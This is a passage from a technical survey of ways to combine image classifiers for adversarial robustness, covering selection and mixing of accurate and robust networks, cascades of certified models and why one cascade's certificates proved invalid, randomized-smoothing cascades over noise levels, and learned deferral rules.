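3. If the selector chooses the robust network and both majorities are clear, return the robust network's class. The certified distance is the smaller of the two, because beyond it either decision might change.
4. If the selector clearly chooses the accurate network, return that network's class without a certificate.
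5. In any other case, return a class only if the two networks agree on it, and otherwise abstain.

Because the bounds come from random samples, the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence and not with certainty.

In the earlier system, a separate selector network had worked much better than an entropy threshold, but Horváth and colleagues found the threshold more effective with smoothing. The threshold is also easier to adjust, because the builder can run the networks once and then calculate the results for any value of θ. Horváth and colleagues scale entropy to lie between 0 and 1, so an even split between two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an entropy of 0.10. Setting θ = 0.1 therefore sends a picture to the accurate network when the robust one is about that unsure or more.

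The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images. The last column gives the share of images that the selector provably keeps with the robust network at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0.

| Threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | Provably kept at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate network only) | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
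| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1 (robust network only) | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100.0% |

At θ = 0.1, the pair's clean accuracy is 22.8 points higher than the robust network's, and its certified accuracy at a distance of 1.0 is 14.0 points lower. Those 14 points are pictures that the robust network provably classifies correctly but that the selector might send to the accurate network. The selector chooses well among the pictures it keeps for the robust network, since about 89% of them (28.2 of every 31.8) have a certified correct answer.

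These distances are small for photographs. An ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0 spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel picture changes each colour value by about two thirds of one 8-bit step. The certificates are also slow to compute. Certifying and classifying the 500 pictures took 23.8 hours on one graphics card, or nearly three minutes per picture, though this covered more than 100 thresholds.

### The margin condition for mixing

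Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the two networks' outputs. If g_i(x) and h_i(x) are the probabilities that the accurate and the robust network give to class i, the mixture gives it

p_i(x) = (1 − α) g_i(x) + α h_i(x)

and returns the class with the highest value. Selection is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1.

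The mixture keeps the robust network's guarantee if the robust network is confident enough. Let y be the robust network's class for the clean picture. Suppose that, under every permitted perturbation, h_y exceeds the probability of any other class by at least m, which is the robust network's margin. Then for any other class i,

p_y − p_i = (1 − α)(g_y − g_i) + α(h_y − h_i) ≥ −(1 − α) + αm

because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − g_i cannot be less than −1. The right-hand side is at least zero, and class y stays on top, whenever

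m ≥ (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.75, the required margin is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Suppose an attacker makes the accurate network give "dog" a probability of 1 for an image of a cat. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.64 and "dog" 0.30, its margin is 0.34. The mixture gives "cat" 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.480 and "dog" 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.475, so it returns the right class. If the robust network gives "cat" only 0.62 and "dog" still 0.30, its margin is 0.32. The mixture then gives "cat" 0.465 and "dog" 0.475, so it returns the wrong class.

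The required margin falls to one ninth at α = 0.9 and rises to 1 at α = 0.5. Below 0.5 no margin is large enough, because the accurate network can then override the robust one even when the robust one assigns its top class a probability of 1. The condition cannot be relaxed without assuming something about the accurate network, which might put all its probability on the runner-up. The system averages probabilities rather than the raw scores used to compute them because raw scores have no upper limit, so an attacker could raise the accurate network's scores enough to overcome any margin.

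The condition gives a certificate if there is a limit on how fast the robust network's probabilities can change. If no class probability changes by more than L per unit of distance, the margin shrinks by at most 2L per unit. A margin of m₀ on the clean picture therefore protects the mixture up to a distance of

r = (m₀ − (1 − α)/α) / 2L

With m₀ = 0.9, L = 0.5 and α = 0.75, the mixture has a certified distance of 0.57, compared with 0.9 for the robust network alone. For most adversarially trained networks, no useful value of L is known, and attacking the network is the only way to estimate the margin.

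### Why mixing improves clean accuracy

The accurate network can correct the robust one only where the robust network's margin is below (1 − α)/α. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network has large margins when it correctly classifies attacked images and small margins when it misclassifies clean ones. Bai and colleagues measured the average gap between the two most likely classes for a pair of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

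| Network | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Under 20-step PGD, right | Under 20-step PGD, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The robust network has roughly the margins that mixing needs, with a median of 0.933 on the attacked pictures it gets right and 0.378 on the clean pictures it gets wrong. But at α = 0.75 the accurate network can overrule it only when its margin is below a third, so at most half of its clean errors can be corrected. Lowering α would allow more corrections, but would also expose more pictures to attack.

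Mixing two models with a fixed weight α gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than retraining a single model. Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNet-34-10s, one trained without perturbations and one with TRADES, and got higher accuracy under PGD than single TRADES networks with the same clean accuracy. The mixture could match instance adaptive adversarial training, with 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under attack. Changing α could also move these figures to about 92.5% and 50%, respectively, with no further training.

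### Adaptive smoothing

Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with a small mixing network that computes α(x) from the two networks' internal features. Ideally, α(x) is low for a clean picture and high for an attacked one. Bai and colleagues prove that some function α(x) would make the mixture right whenever either network is right, provided that no input lies within ε of two pictures with different labels. This function is again the perfect chooser, but the proof defines it using the true label and so doesn't show how to find it.

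The mixing network is adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs. Earlier researchers had defeated the original detector by attacking it together with the classifier, so Bai and colleagues trained theirs on attacks designed to lower α as well. Their robust ResNet-18 was right on 93.01% of attacked training pictures but only 45.55% of attacked test pictures. A mixing network trained on those training pictures only to reduce the mixture's errors would therefore have few examples of the robust network failing, and any other rule learned from them would have the same problem. Bai and colleagues added a loss term that directly trains the mixing network on which of the two models to favour.

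The choice of training attack made a large difference. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. "Partial PGD" does not use the mixing network's gradient, while "full PGD" and AutoAttack do. "AutoAttack+" adds an attack designed to lower α. The robust network alone has 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Mixing network trained on | Clean | Partial PGD | Full PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack+ |
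|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| Full PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| Attacks from AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The mixing network trained on partial PGD seems to lose no accuracy against that attack, but AutoAttack lowers the mixture's accuracy to 23.54%. Training on two of AutoAttack's components recovers most of the difference. A new kind of attack might therefore lower accuracy further than these figures suggest. The margin condition gives some protection, because setting a minimum value for α(x) preserves the guarantee for every image whose margin is large enough for that minimum.

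With a stronger robust network, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ attack ε of 8/255. AutoAttack could use the gradients of the whole system, including the mixing network. When Bai and colleagues submitted the paper in 2023, this was the second most robust CIFAR-100 system on the RobustBench leaderboard, and its clean accuracy was ten percentage points higher than that of any other listed model. A successor from the same group has since achieved higher robust accuracy.

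### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed α and changes the networks' confidence instead. It makes the accurate network give all its probability to its top class. The network is then fully confident in its correct answers on clean images. Its behaviour under attack hardly changes, because it was already almost fully confident there.

The system also reshapes the robust network's scores to separate large margins from small ones. It standardises the scores, adds a constant c, pushes low values towards zero, raises the rest to a power p and multiplies by s. With p = 3 and s = 0.2, and ignoring the other steps, scores of 2 and 1 become 1.6 and 0.2, and the gap grows from 1 to 1.4. Scores of 1 and 0.8 become 0.2 and 0.10, and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.10.

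The margin condition then determines the settings.

1. Attack the robust network and keep the pictures that it still gets right.
2. For each combination of s, p and c, find the margin q that all but the lowest 1.5% of those pictures reach (1% on ImageNet).
3. Count the robust network's clean errors with a margin of at least q, which the accurate network cannot correct.
4. Choose the combination with the fewest such errors, and set α = 1/(1 + q), so that the required margin is exactly q.

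The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop once the attack has run, and neither network needs retraining.

The next table compares each mixture with its robust network. The adaptive smoothing results use AutoAttack. The MixedNUTS results use a version of AutoAttack strengthened to get around the accurate network's all-or-nothing output, which has no useful gradient. Some of the robust networks' figures are calculated from the reported changes.

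| Data and attack ε | System | Robust network: clean | Robust network: attacked | Mixture: clean | Mixture: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adaptive smoothing | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adaptive smoothing | 75.22% | 42.67% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MixedNUTS | 75.22% | 42.67% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
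| ImageNet, 4/255 | MixedNUTS | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS is 7.86 percentage points more accurate than the robust network on clean images and 0.87 points less accurate on attacked images. If all errors count equally, it beats the robust network unless more than 90% of images are attacked. Adaptive smoothing beats the robust network unless more than 72% of images are attacked, and it beats MixedNUTS only if fewer than about 41% are.

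The pair is larger than either network alone, so part of the gain could come from size. Bai and colleagues trained a single TRADES network as large as a CIFAR-10 pair and found it no better than the smaller one, though they suspect the training schedule did not suit the larger network.

Better single networks have weakened the case for mixing. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the mixture with the smallest clean-accuracy gap on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was adaptive smoothing, but the leaderboard's top model is 7.2 points more robust than adaptive smoothing and only 1.6 points less accurate on clean pictures. The top ImageNet model has 3.6 points more robust accuracy than MixedNUTS and 2.7 points less clean accuracy. A mixture can use such a model as its robust half, so mixing might still improve on its clean accuracy.

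### The accurate network's confident errors

An ordinary network's confidence does not reveal an attack. The accurate ResNet-18 was more confident in its wrong answers under attack than in its correct answers on clean images.

In a mixture under attack, the worst case assumed by the margin condition is also the usual case. If the accurate network's probability for a wrong class never exceeded its probability for the correct class by more than k, the required margin would be only k(1 − α)/α. At α = 0.75 and k = 0.3 this is 0.1, so many more images would be safe. But an ordinary network under attack has a k of almost 1, so at the same α an attacker only has to bring the robust network's margin below a third, without fooling that network.

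Selection has a similar weakness. With an entropy threshold, the attacker only has to push the robust network's entropy above the threshold to send the picture to the accurate network, which may misclassify it because of the same perturbation. If a separate selector chooses the network, the attacker can target the selector instead, with the same result. The damage can be greater than in a mixture because the accurate network alone determines the output.

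Abstaining when the robust network is unsure and the two networks disagree would prevent many of these errors. It would also lose most of the gain on clean images, because the networks disagree whenever the accurate one corrects the robust one.

An accurate network that lost confidence under attack would help both designs, but confidence-calibrated adversarial training does not achieve this reliably against strong attacks.

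### When to select and when to mix

Selection suits a system that must attach a certificate to some of its answers. Once the selector provably chooses the robust network, the certificate holds however small that network's margin is. This matters for randomized-smoothing networks, which often stay correct under large perturbations with only a narrow majority. Bai and colleagues found such networks less suitable for mixing than networks with a limit on how fast their outputs change. Images sent to the accurate network, however, have no protection.

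Mixing suits an adversarially trained network that has no certificate but keeps large margins under attack. The robust network contributes to every prediction, and the owner can change the balance between the two networks after training. Both networks have to run on every image, but the robust one is often the larger, and MixedNUTS needed as little as 25% more computation than its robust network alone.

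Neither design is more robust than its robust network alone. In every row of the last table, the mixture has lower accuracy under attack than the robust network, and a selection system can certify only images that its robust network certifies. To withstand larger perturbations, a system needs another model trained with a larger ε and a way to decide when to use it.

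## Passing inputs along a fixed sequence of models

A cascade tries its models in a fixed order and can return the first answer that comes with a proof. Combining certified models this way does not guarantee a certified system. Researchers reported large gains from such a cascade in 2018, but another group showed in 2022 that its certificates were invalid. A newer cascade, which varies the amount of noise added to the input, has a valid certificate.

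### Answering with the first certified model

In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained networks to minimise a provable upper bound on their worst-case loss. The bound makes certification possible, but it penalises large weights so heavily that many filters shrink to zero, leaving much of even a large network's capacity unused. Wong and colleagues therefore trained several networks in sequence.

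1. Train a network at the chosen ε on all the training pictures.
2. Remove the pictures for which it can certify its prediction.
3. Train the next network on the remaining pictures, and repeat.

A new image goes through the networks in the same order, and the cascade returns the first prediction that a network can certify. If no network can certify its prediction, the cascade gives no certificate, though the version that later researchers attacked still returns the last network's label. All the networks are trained at the same ε, unlike those in the proposed pool, but a pool that passed images along in this way would have the same flaw.

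The table gives some of the errors that Wong and colleagues reported for ℓ∞ attacks. The certified error is the share of test images without a certified correct answer.

| Data and ε | Certified error, one network | Certified error, cascade | Clean error, one network | Clean error, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (small network) | 4.99% | 3.13% | 1.37% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (ResNet) | 46.11% | 36.41% | 31.72% | 35.93% |
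| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (ResNet) | 78.22% | 70.95% | 71.33% | 70.77% |

The cascade's certified error of 36.41% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 looked like a large advance, since the best earlier result was 80%. The cascade usually had a higher clean error than a single network. Wong and colleagues expected this, because a cascade tends to make the clean and certified errors match. The later networks also train only on the images left over from earlier stages, so they are probably poor at classifying anything else.

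### Why the certificate is invalid

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificate can be wrong even when every network's own certificate is sound. Their counterexample needs only two networks and an image x.

1. At x, network 1 cannot certify its prediction. Network 2 certifies class A, so the cascade returns A and claims that no perturbation within ε can change this answer.
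2. The attacker moves the picture to a point x′ within ε of x, where network 1 certifies class B.
3. The cascade runs network 1 first, so it returns B. Network 2 would still return A at x′, as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade never gets that far.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, ε is 1 and x is at 0. Network 1 returns A to the left of −0.5 and B to the right of it. Its boundary is 0.5 from x, so it cannot certify its prediction there. Network 2 returns A to the left of 1.5, so it certifies A at x. An attacker who moves the input to 0.8 puts it 1.3 from network 1's boundary. Network 1 then certifies B, and the cascade returns B.

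The attacker can also fool the cascade on a picture that network 1 certifies. Suppose network 1 returns A at x, and x is 1.2 away from network 1's decision boundary. If the attacker moves the picture 0.5 towards the boundary, it is still 0.7 away, so network 1 still returns A. But network 1 can no longer certify that answer, so the cascade passes the picture to network 2, which may return B.

In both cases the networks' certificates are correct, but they cover only the networks' labels. A certified selector also has to cover the choice of which network answers.

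### Attacking the cascade

Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack.

1. Record the cascade's label for x. List every network that gives x a different label, and add the last network to the list.
2. For each listed network, use PGD to look for a perturbation within ε that lets this network certify its wrong label and stops every earlier network from certifying anything. The last network needs only a wrong label, because the cascade returns its answer even without a certificate.
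3. Stop at the first perturbation that changes the cascade's label.

The attack can skip any other network that returns the same label as the cascade at x. Such a network can't certify a different label at any point within ε of x, because that certificate would also cover x, where the network returns the cascade's label.

Computing certificates at every step is slow, so the attack instead raises the target network's score for its wrong class and pushes the earlier networks towards giving every class the same probability. Mangal and colleagues ran it for 100 steps against the networks that Wong and colleagues had published. The table gives six of their fifteen results.

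| Data and architecture | Norm and ε | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, exact bound | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, small | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, large | ℓ2, 1.58 | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, large | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
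| CIFAR-10, small | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 51.65% | 58.65% | 56.68% |

In the second row, the attack succeeded on 88.87% of the digits that the cascade classified correctly and marked as certified. The gap between claimed and actual accuracy is largest in the first row, where the claimed accuracy was 96.33% (rounded up to 97% in the paper's abstract) and the accuracy under attack was 11.17%. The first network in that cascade certifies 95.54% of the digits by itself. Nearly all the successful attacks must therefore have been on digits for which the first network had a valid certificate, and they succeeded because the cascade passed those digits to later networks. The first network alone would have been far more robust than the full cascade.

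The damage on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. In Mangal and colleagues' results, the cascade's accuracy under attack was below the best single network's certified accuracy for only seven of the fifteen cascades, all on MNIST, although they write that this is almost always the case. The CIFAR-10 cascades stayed 1 to 7 points above the best single network. A stronger attack might close this gap. On one MNIST cascade, attacking the real certificates instead of the easier-to-compute goals lowered accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%, though each batch took about 70 times as long.

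Mangal and colleagues did not attack the cascade with the 36.41% error, because the published version contained only one network. The cascade's certificate has the same flaw, so 36.41% is not a valid bound.

### Voting instead of taking turns

Mangal and colleagues also propose a way of combining certified networks that does preserve soundness. Every network votes, possibly with different weights, and the system returns the class with the most votes. It certifies this class, A, only if

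votes from networks that certify A > votes from networks that certify nothing + votes from networks that certify B

for every other class B. A network that certifies its answer cannot change its vote within ε. In the worst case, every network without a certificate switches to the same rival class, and the condition requires A to win even then. With three equal votes, two certificates for A are enough, because the third network cannot outvote them. One certificate for A is not enough, even if all three networks currently return A.

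In principle, a majority vote among networks can certify more pictures than any one of them can alone. Suppose three networks each certify the correct class on 50 of 100 pictures, and exactly two networks certify each of 75 pictures. The vote then certifies all 75.

Mangal and colleagues did not get this gain from real networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best small network had a certified accuracy of 46.43%, while equal voting among Wong and colleagues' networks had only 18.58%. Those networks certify mostly different pictures, because each trained on the pictures the earlier ones could not certify. When the voting weights were learned, the first network received more than 99% of the weight, and the vote matched its 46.43%. Three networks trained separately on all the data certified mostly the same pictures, and equal voting among them had a certified accuracy of 43.48%.

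Voting would probably also work badly with models trained at different ε. A model trained at a small ε can rarely certify anything at a larger ε, and each model without a certificate counts against the result.

### Randomized smoothing

The cascade with a valid certificate uses randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture that ACES also relies on. The noise in each colour value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a classifier f gives the winning class to a noisy copy of the picture x. If p is more than one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

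r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and 2.33 at 0.99. The formula works because σ · Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the picture, changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance, whatever f is. It reaches zero when p falls to one half, so its value at x is a distance within which the class is certain to keep its majority.

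A program can only estimate a lower bound on p from random samples, which limits the certified radius. With 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the bound is at most about 0.9993 even if every sample gets the same class, so the certified radius is at most about 3.2σ.

More noise therefore allows larger certificates, but it also hides more of the picture. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) measured this on ImageNet with a method from Carlini and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise from a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy from 78.8% to 30.6%, counting abstentions as errors. Choosing σ for a smoothed classifier thus involves the same compromise as choosing a training ε.

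### A cascade over noise levels

Jeong and Shin cite a proof that freely choosing σ for each picture to avoid the compromise does not give a valid certificate, since a perturbed picture might get a different σ from the original. Their cascade instead uses a fixed set of noise levels, starting with the largest.

1. Run the classifier at the largest σ. If some class has a probability above a threshold p₀, return it.
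2. Otherwise, move to the next smaller σ and apply the same test.
3. If no class passes the test at the smallest σ, abstain.

The threshold p₀ is normally 0.5. An image that can be certified under heavy noise gets a large certificate, and the others may still get a smaller one at a lower noise level. Since the same diffusion model handles every noise level, the cascade doesn't need a separately trained network for each.

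Suppose the cascade stops at noise level σₖ and returns class A. Let pₖ(A) be the probability of A at that level, and let pⱼ(B) be the probability of another class B at a larger level σⱼ. For p₀ = 0.5, Jeong and Shin's Theorem 3.1 guarantees the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = min{ σₖ · Φ⁻¹(pₖ(A)), min over j > k and B ≠ A of σⱼ · Φ⁻¹(1 − pⱼ(B)) }

The first term is the usual smoothing radius, within which the classifier at σₖ continues to give A a majority. The second term covers the classifiers at larger noise levels, which run first. Each of them may abstain or return A without changing the result, so they can change it only if one of them gives another class a majority. For the probability of class B to rise from pⱼ(B) to one half, the perturbation must be at least σⱼ · Φ⁻¹(1 − pⱼ(B)). A perturbation smaller than both terms therefore cannot change the result.

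This rules out both attacks on Wong and colleagues' cascade. An earlier classifier cannot start returning a wrong class within the radius, because the second term measures how close it is to doing so. The classifier that answered cannot start abstaining, because it needs only a majority to answer and the first term guarantees that majority. A network in Wong and colleagues' cascade needed a full certificate to answer, and a small perturbation could make it lose that certificate.

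Suppose a cascade uses noise levels of 1.0 and then 0.25. The second classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.99, so its radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The joint radius depends on the most likely wrong class at the first level.

| Wrong class's probability at σ = 1.0 | Limit from first classifier | Limit from second classifier | Joint radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
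| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| 0.55 | returns the wrong class | not used | none |

The second classifier has the same confidence in every row, but the first can remove most of the second's certified radius or prevent the second from running. Below a probability of about 0.28, the first classifier has no effect on the radius.

Jeong and Shin also describe a rule that is less sensitive to the first classifier. It runs all the classifiers and returns the answer with the largest individual radius. The rule's certified radius is half the difference between that radius and the highest value of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) for any other class at any noise level. In the example, this gives 0.55 when the wrong class has a probability of 0.30 and 0.35 when it has 0.45. The drawbacks are that the rule has to run every classifier on every picture and needs more precise estimates of the probabilities.

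### What the noise cascade gains

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at several ℓ2 radii. The column for radius 0 is clean accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. A dash marks radii beyond the limit of about 3.2 times the largest σ in the system.

| System | Noise levels | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.25 | 78.8% | 61.4% | – | – | – |
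| Single classifier | 0.50 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | – |
| Single classifier | 1.00 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade | 0.50, 0.25 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 22.8% | – |
| Cascade | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 1.00, 0.50, 0.25 | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

Jeong and Shin's main result is the improvement from the third row to the last. Clean accuracy rises from 30.6% to 72.5%, and accuracy at a radius of 2.0 rises from 12.6% to 14.1%. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the cascade. Fine-tuning the diffusion model adds 3.5 points of clean accuracy and slightly lowers accuracy at a radius of 2.0.

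This gain overstates the benefit to most builders because it is measured against a classifier with 30.6% clean accuracy, which they would be unlikely to choose. At a radius of 0.5, the single classifier with σ = 0.25 is 17.4 points better than the best three-level cascade. At 1.0, the single classifier with σ = 0.50 is 11.1 points better. Jeong and Shin object to comparing the cascade with the best single classifier at each radius, because no real system knows in advance which σ suits an image. That is fair, but a builder who cares only about small perturbations can use σ = 0.25 for every image.

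The two-level cascade is stronger evidence for passing inputs between noise levels. Its clean accuracy is 9.2 points higher than that of the single classifier with σ = 0.50, and its certified accuracy is within a point of that classifier's at all other radii. The gain is clear and backed by a proof. As with ACES, though, the perturbations are very small for photographs.

Confident errors seem to limit the cascade on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0, the single classifier abstained on 43.8% of the test images and was confidently wrong on 7.6%. The cascade reduced abstentions to 5.0% but raised confident errors to 14.5%. Each additional level can give a wrong class a majority, and the cascade cannot correct that error later. The fine-tuning is meant to turn confident errors into abstentions. It trains the diffusion model on images where two noisy copies get the same wrong class, so that the two answers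 differ. One version reduced confident errors to 11.4%.

Raising the threshold p₀ also reduces confident errors. Increasing it from 0.5 to 0.6 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

Jeong and Shin also built cascades from classifiers trained separately for each noise level, without a shared diffusion model. With one training method, clean accuracy fell from 87.0% for the single classifier at σ = 0.25 to 70.7% for the three-level cascade. With another, it fell from 84.9% to 57.6%. With the shared diffusion model, before fine-tuning, it fell only from 89.5% to 80.5%. Jeong and Shin suggest that separate training makes the classifiers disagree more often. The second method gave larger certificates than the first at each noise level, but its cascade had lower clean accuracy, so good individual models do not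 guarantee a good cascade.

Inference is slow. One smoothed prediction with 10,000 samples took about 10 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 5 minutes on ImageNet. The cascade took only about 1.5 times as long on CIFAR-10, because many images stop at the first level.

A pool of adversarially trained networks could follow the same order as this cascade, from the largest training ε to the smallest. The reverse order would be dangerous, because an ordinary network at the front would confidently mislabel attacked images before any robust network could run. The theorem would not apply to either order, because it requires a limit on how fast each model's probabilities can change, and adversarial training does not provide a useful one.

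### Answering only where the models agree

A system can also run all its models and abstain when they disagree. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) prove a guarantee for this rule when the learner does not know what perturbations the attacker may use. They assume that the set of permitted perturbations belongs to one of k families, each made up of nested sets. For example, ℓ∞ limits of every size form one family, and ℓ2 limits form another.

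The learner trains one classifier for each of the k perturbation families and returns a class only if all k classifiers agree on it. The guarantee is for the robust error with detection, which doesn't count abstaining on a perturbed input as an error. If the attack belongs to the second family, the second classifier is right under nearly every permitted perturbation. Whenever it is right, the system either returns the right class or abstains. On clean inputs, all the classifiers are nearly always right, so they nearly always agree. The number of training examples the guarantee requires grows roughly with the square of k, because the small errors of all the classifiers add up.

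One example has two inputs on a line, at −3 and 3, with different labels. The attacker can move the left input by up to a and the right one by up to b, where a + b is at most 6, but the learner knows neither number. Wherever the learner puts a single boundary between the inputs, some values of a and b let the attacker cross it. The learner therefore trains two classifiers, one with its boundary close to 3 and the other with its boundary close to −3. They disagree everywhere between the two inputs, so the system abstains there and never returns a wrong class. But it abstains even when an input moves only slightly towards the other, so it would score much worse if abstaining on small perturbations were penalised.

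The guarantee assumes that some available classifier makes no errors under the true attack. Under that assumption, a single family does not need abstention, because the learner can find the largest perturbation limit at which some classifier fits the training data perfectly and use that classifier. A pool of models trained in the same norm and differing only in training ε would then need just one model. Yang and colleagues' work suggests that an error-free classifier may exist for photographs, but current training methods do not find one. Lechner and colleagues show that without the assumption, learning from examples alone can be impossible even with a single family.

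The rule works with any pool of models. It loses the extra clean accuracy of the less robust models, but an attacker has to get every model to return the same wrong class.

### Cascades of verifiers

Some recent cascades use a single network and pass the picture through a sequence of verifiers, methods for proving that the network's answer cannot change. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) starts with the fastest verifier and moves to a slower, more precise one only if the first fails to find a proof. This is sound because the network returns the same label whichever verifier succeeds, and a valid proof about that network remains valid even if other verifiers failed to find one. In Wong and colleagues' cascade, by contrast, the outcome of each certification decided which network's label the system returned.

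*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to each wrong class separately. To certify a digit as a 3, a verifier has to prove that none of the other nine classes can overtake class 3. Most of these proofs are easy, so the paper's method, CORE, uses the verifier that needs the most computation only for classes that the faster ones cannot rule out. It stops as soon as the most precise verifier fails on any class, because the image then cannot be certified.

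The test used MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε = 0.1 and a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. The table orders the methods by time per image.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-precision verifier only | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| CORE with a faster final stage | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| CORE | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| Earlier cascade, medium then most precise | 86.15% | 91.86 |
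| Earlier cascade, cheapest then most precise | 86.15% | 168.33 |
| Most precise verifier only | 86.15% | 328.98 |

The fastest verifier certified only 12.31% of the images. A PGD attack left 90.00% correctly classified, so a better verifier could improve on the certified accuracy of the most precise one by at most 3.85 points. Every cascade in the table matches the most precise verifier's certified accuracy, and the fastest cascade takes 86% less time. Someone building a pool of models could use such a cascade to certify each model in less time, but it cannot make a model more robust, and certification is still slow, at 45 minutes per handwritten digit.

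## Learning a rule that assigns inputs to models

Unlike a cascade, a learned deferral rule uses the input to pick one model directly, so the system runs only the rule and that model. Mao's thesis contains much of the theory for training such a rule, but its guarantees and experiments do not account for an attacker.

### The deferral loss

Researchers call this problem learning to defer. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) distinguishes one-stage methods, which train the predictor and the rule together, from two-stage methods, which train the predictor first and then train the rule with the predictor fixed. The two-stage approach suits a pool because the pool's models are already trained when work on the rule begins.

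Number the models from 0 to J, where model 0 is the predictor and the rest are the experts. For a picture x with true label y, let cⱼ(x, y) be the cost of letting model j answer. If the rule r picks model k, the deferral loss is that model's cost:

L(r, x, y) = c_k(x, y), where k = r(x)

For model 0 the cost is just its error, and for an expert it is usually its error plus a consultation fee:

cⱼ(x, y) = αⱼ · eⱼ(x, y) + βⱼ

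Here eⱼ(x, y) is 1 if expert j mislabels the picture and 0 otherwise, αⱼ is the penalty for that error, and βⱼ is the penalty for deferring to expert j at all. With αⱼ = 0.9 and βⱼ = 0.1, the total penalty for deferring is 0.1 when the expert is right and 1 when it is wrong.

Nobody can train a network on this loss directly, because a small change in the rule's scores either leaves the choice of model as it was or switches it abruptly. Mao therefore uses a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. Let sⱼ(x) be the probability that the rule's network gives to model j, and let the rule pick the model with the highest probability. One of Mao's surrogates, based on the logistic loss that classifiers normally train on, is

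S(r, x, y) = −Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y)) log sⱼ(x)

Without fees, a model's weight in this sum is 1 if it labels the picture correctly and 0 otherwise, so training raises the probabilities of the correct models. If models 0 and 1 are right and model 2 is wrong, the loss is lowest when the rule gives one half to each of models 0 and 1. Over many pictures that the rule treats alike, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the models' accuracies on those pictures, so the rule picks the most accurate model.

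### What a consistency bound guarantees

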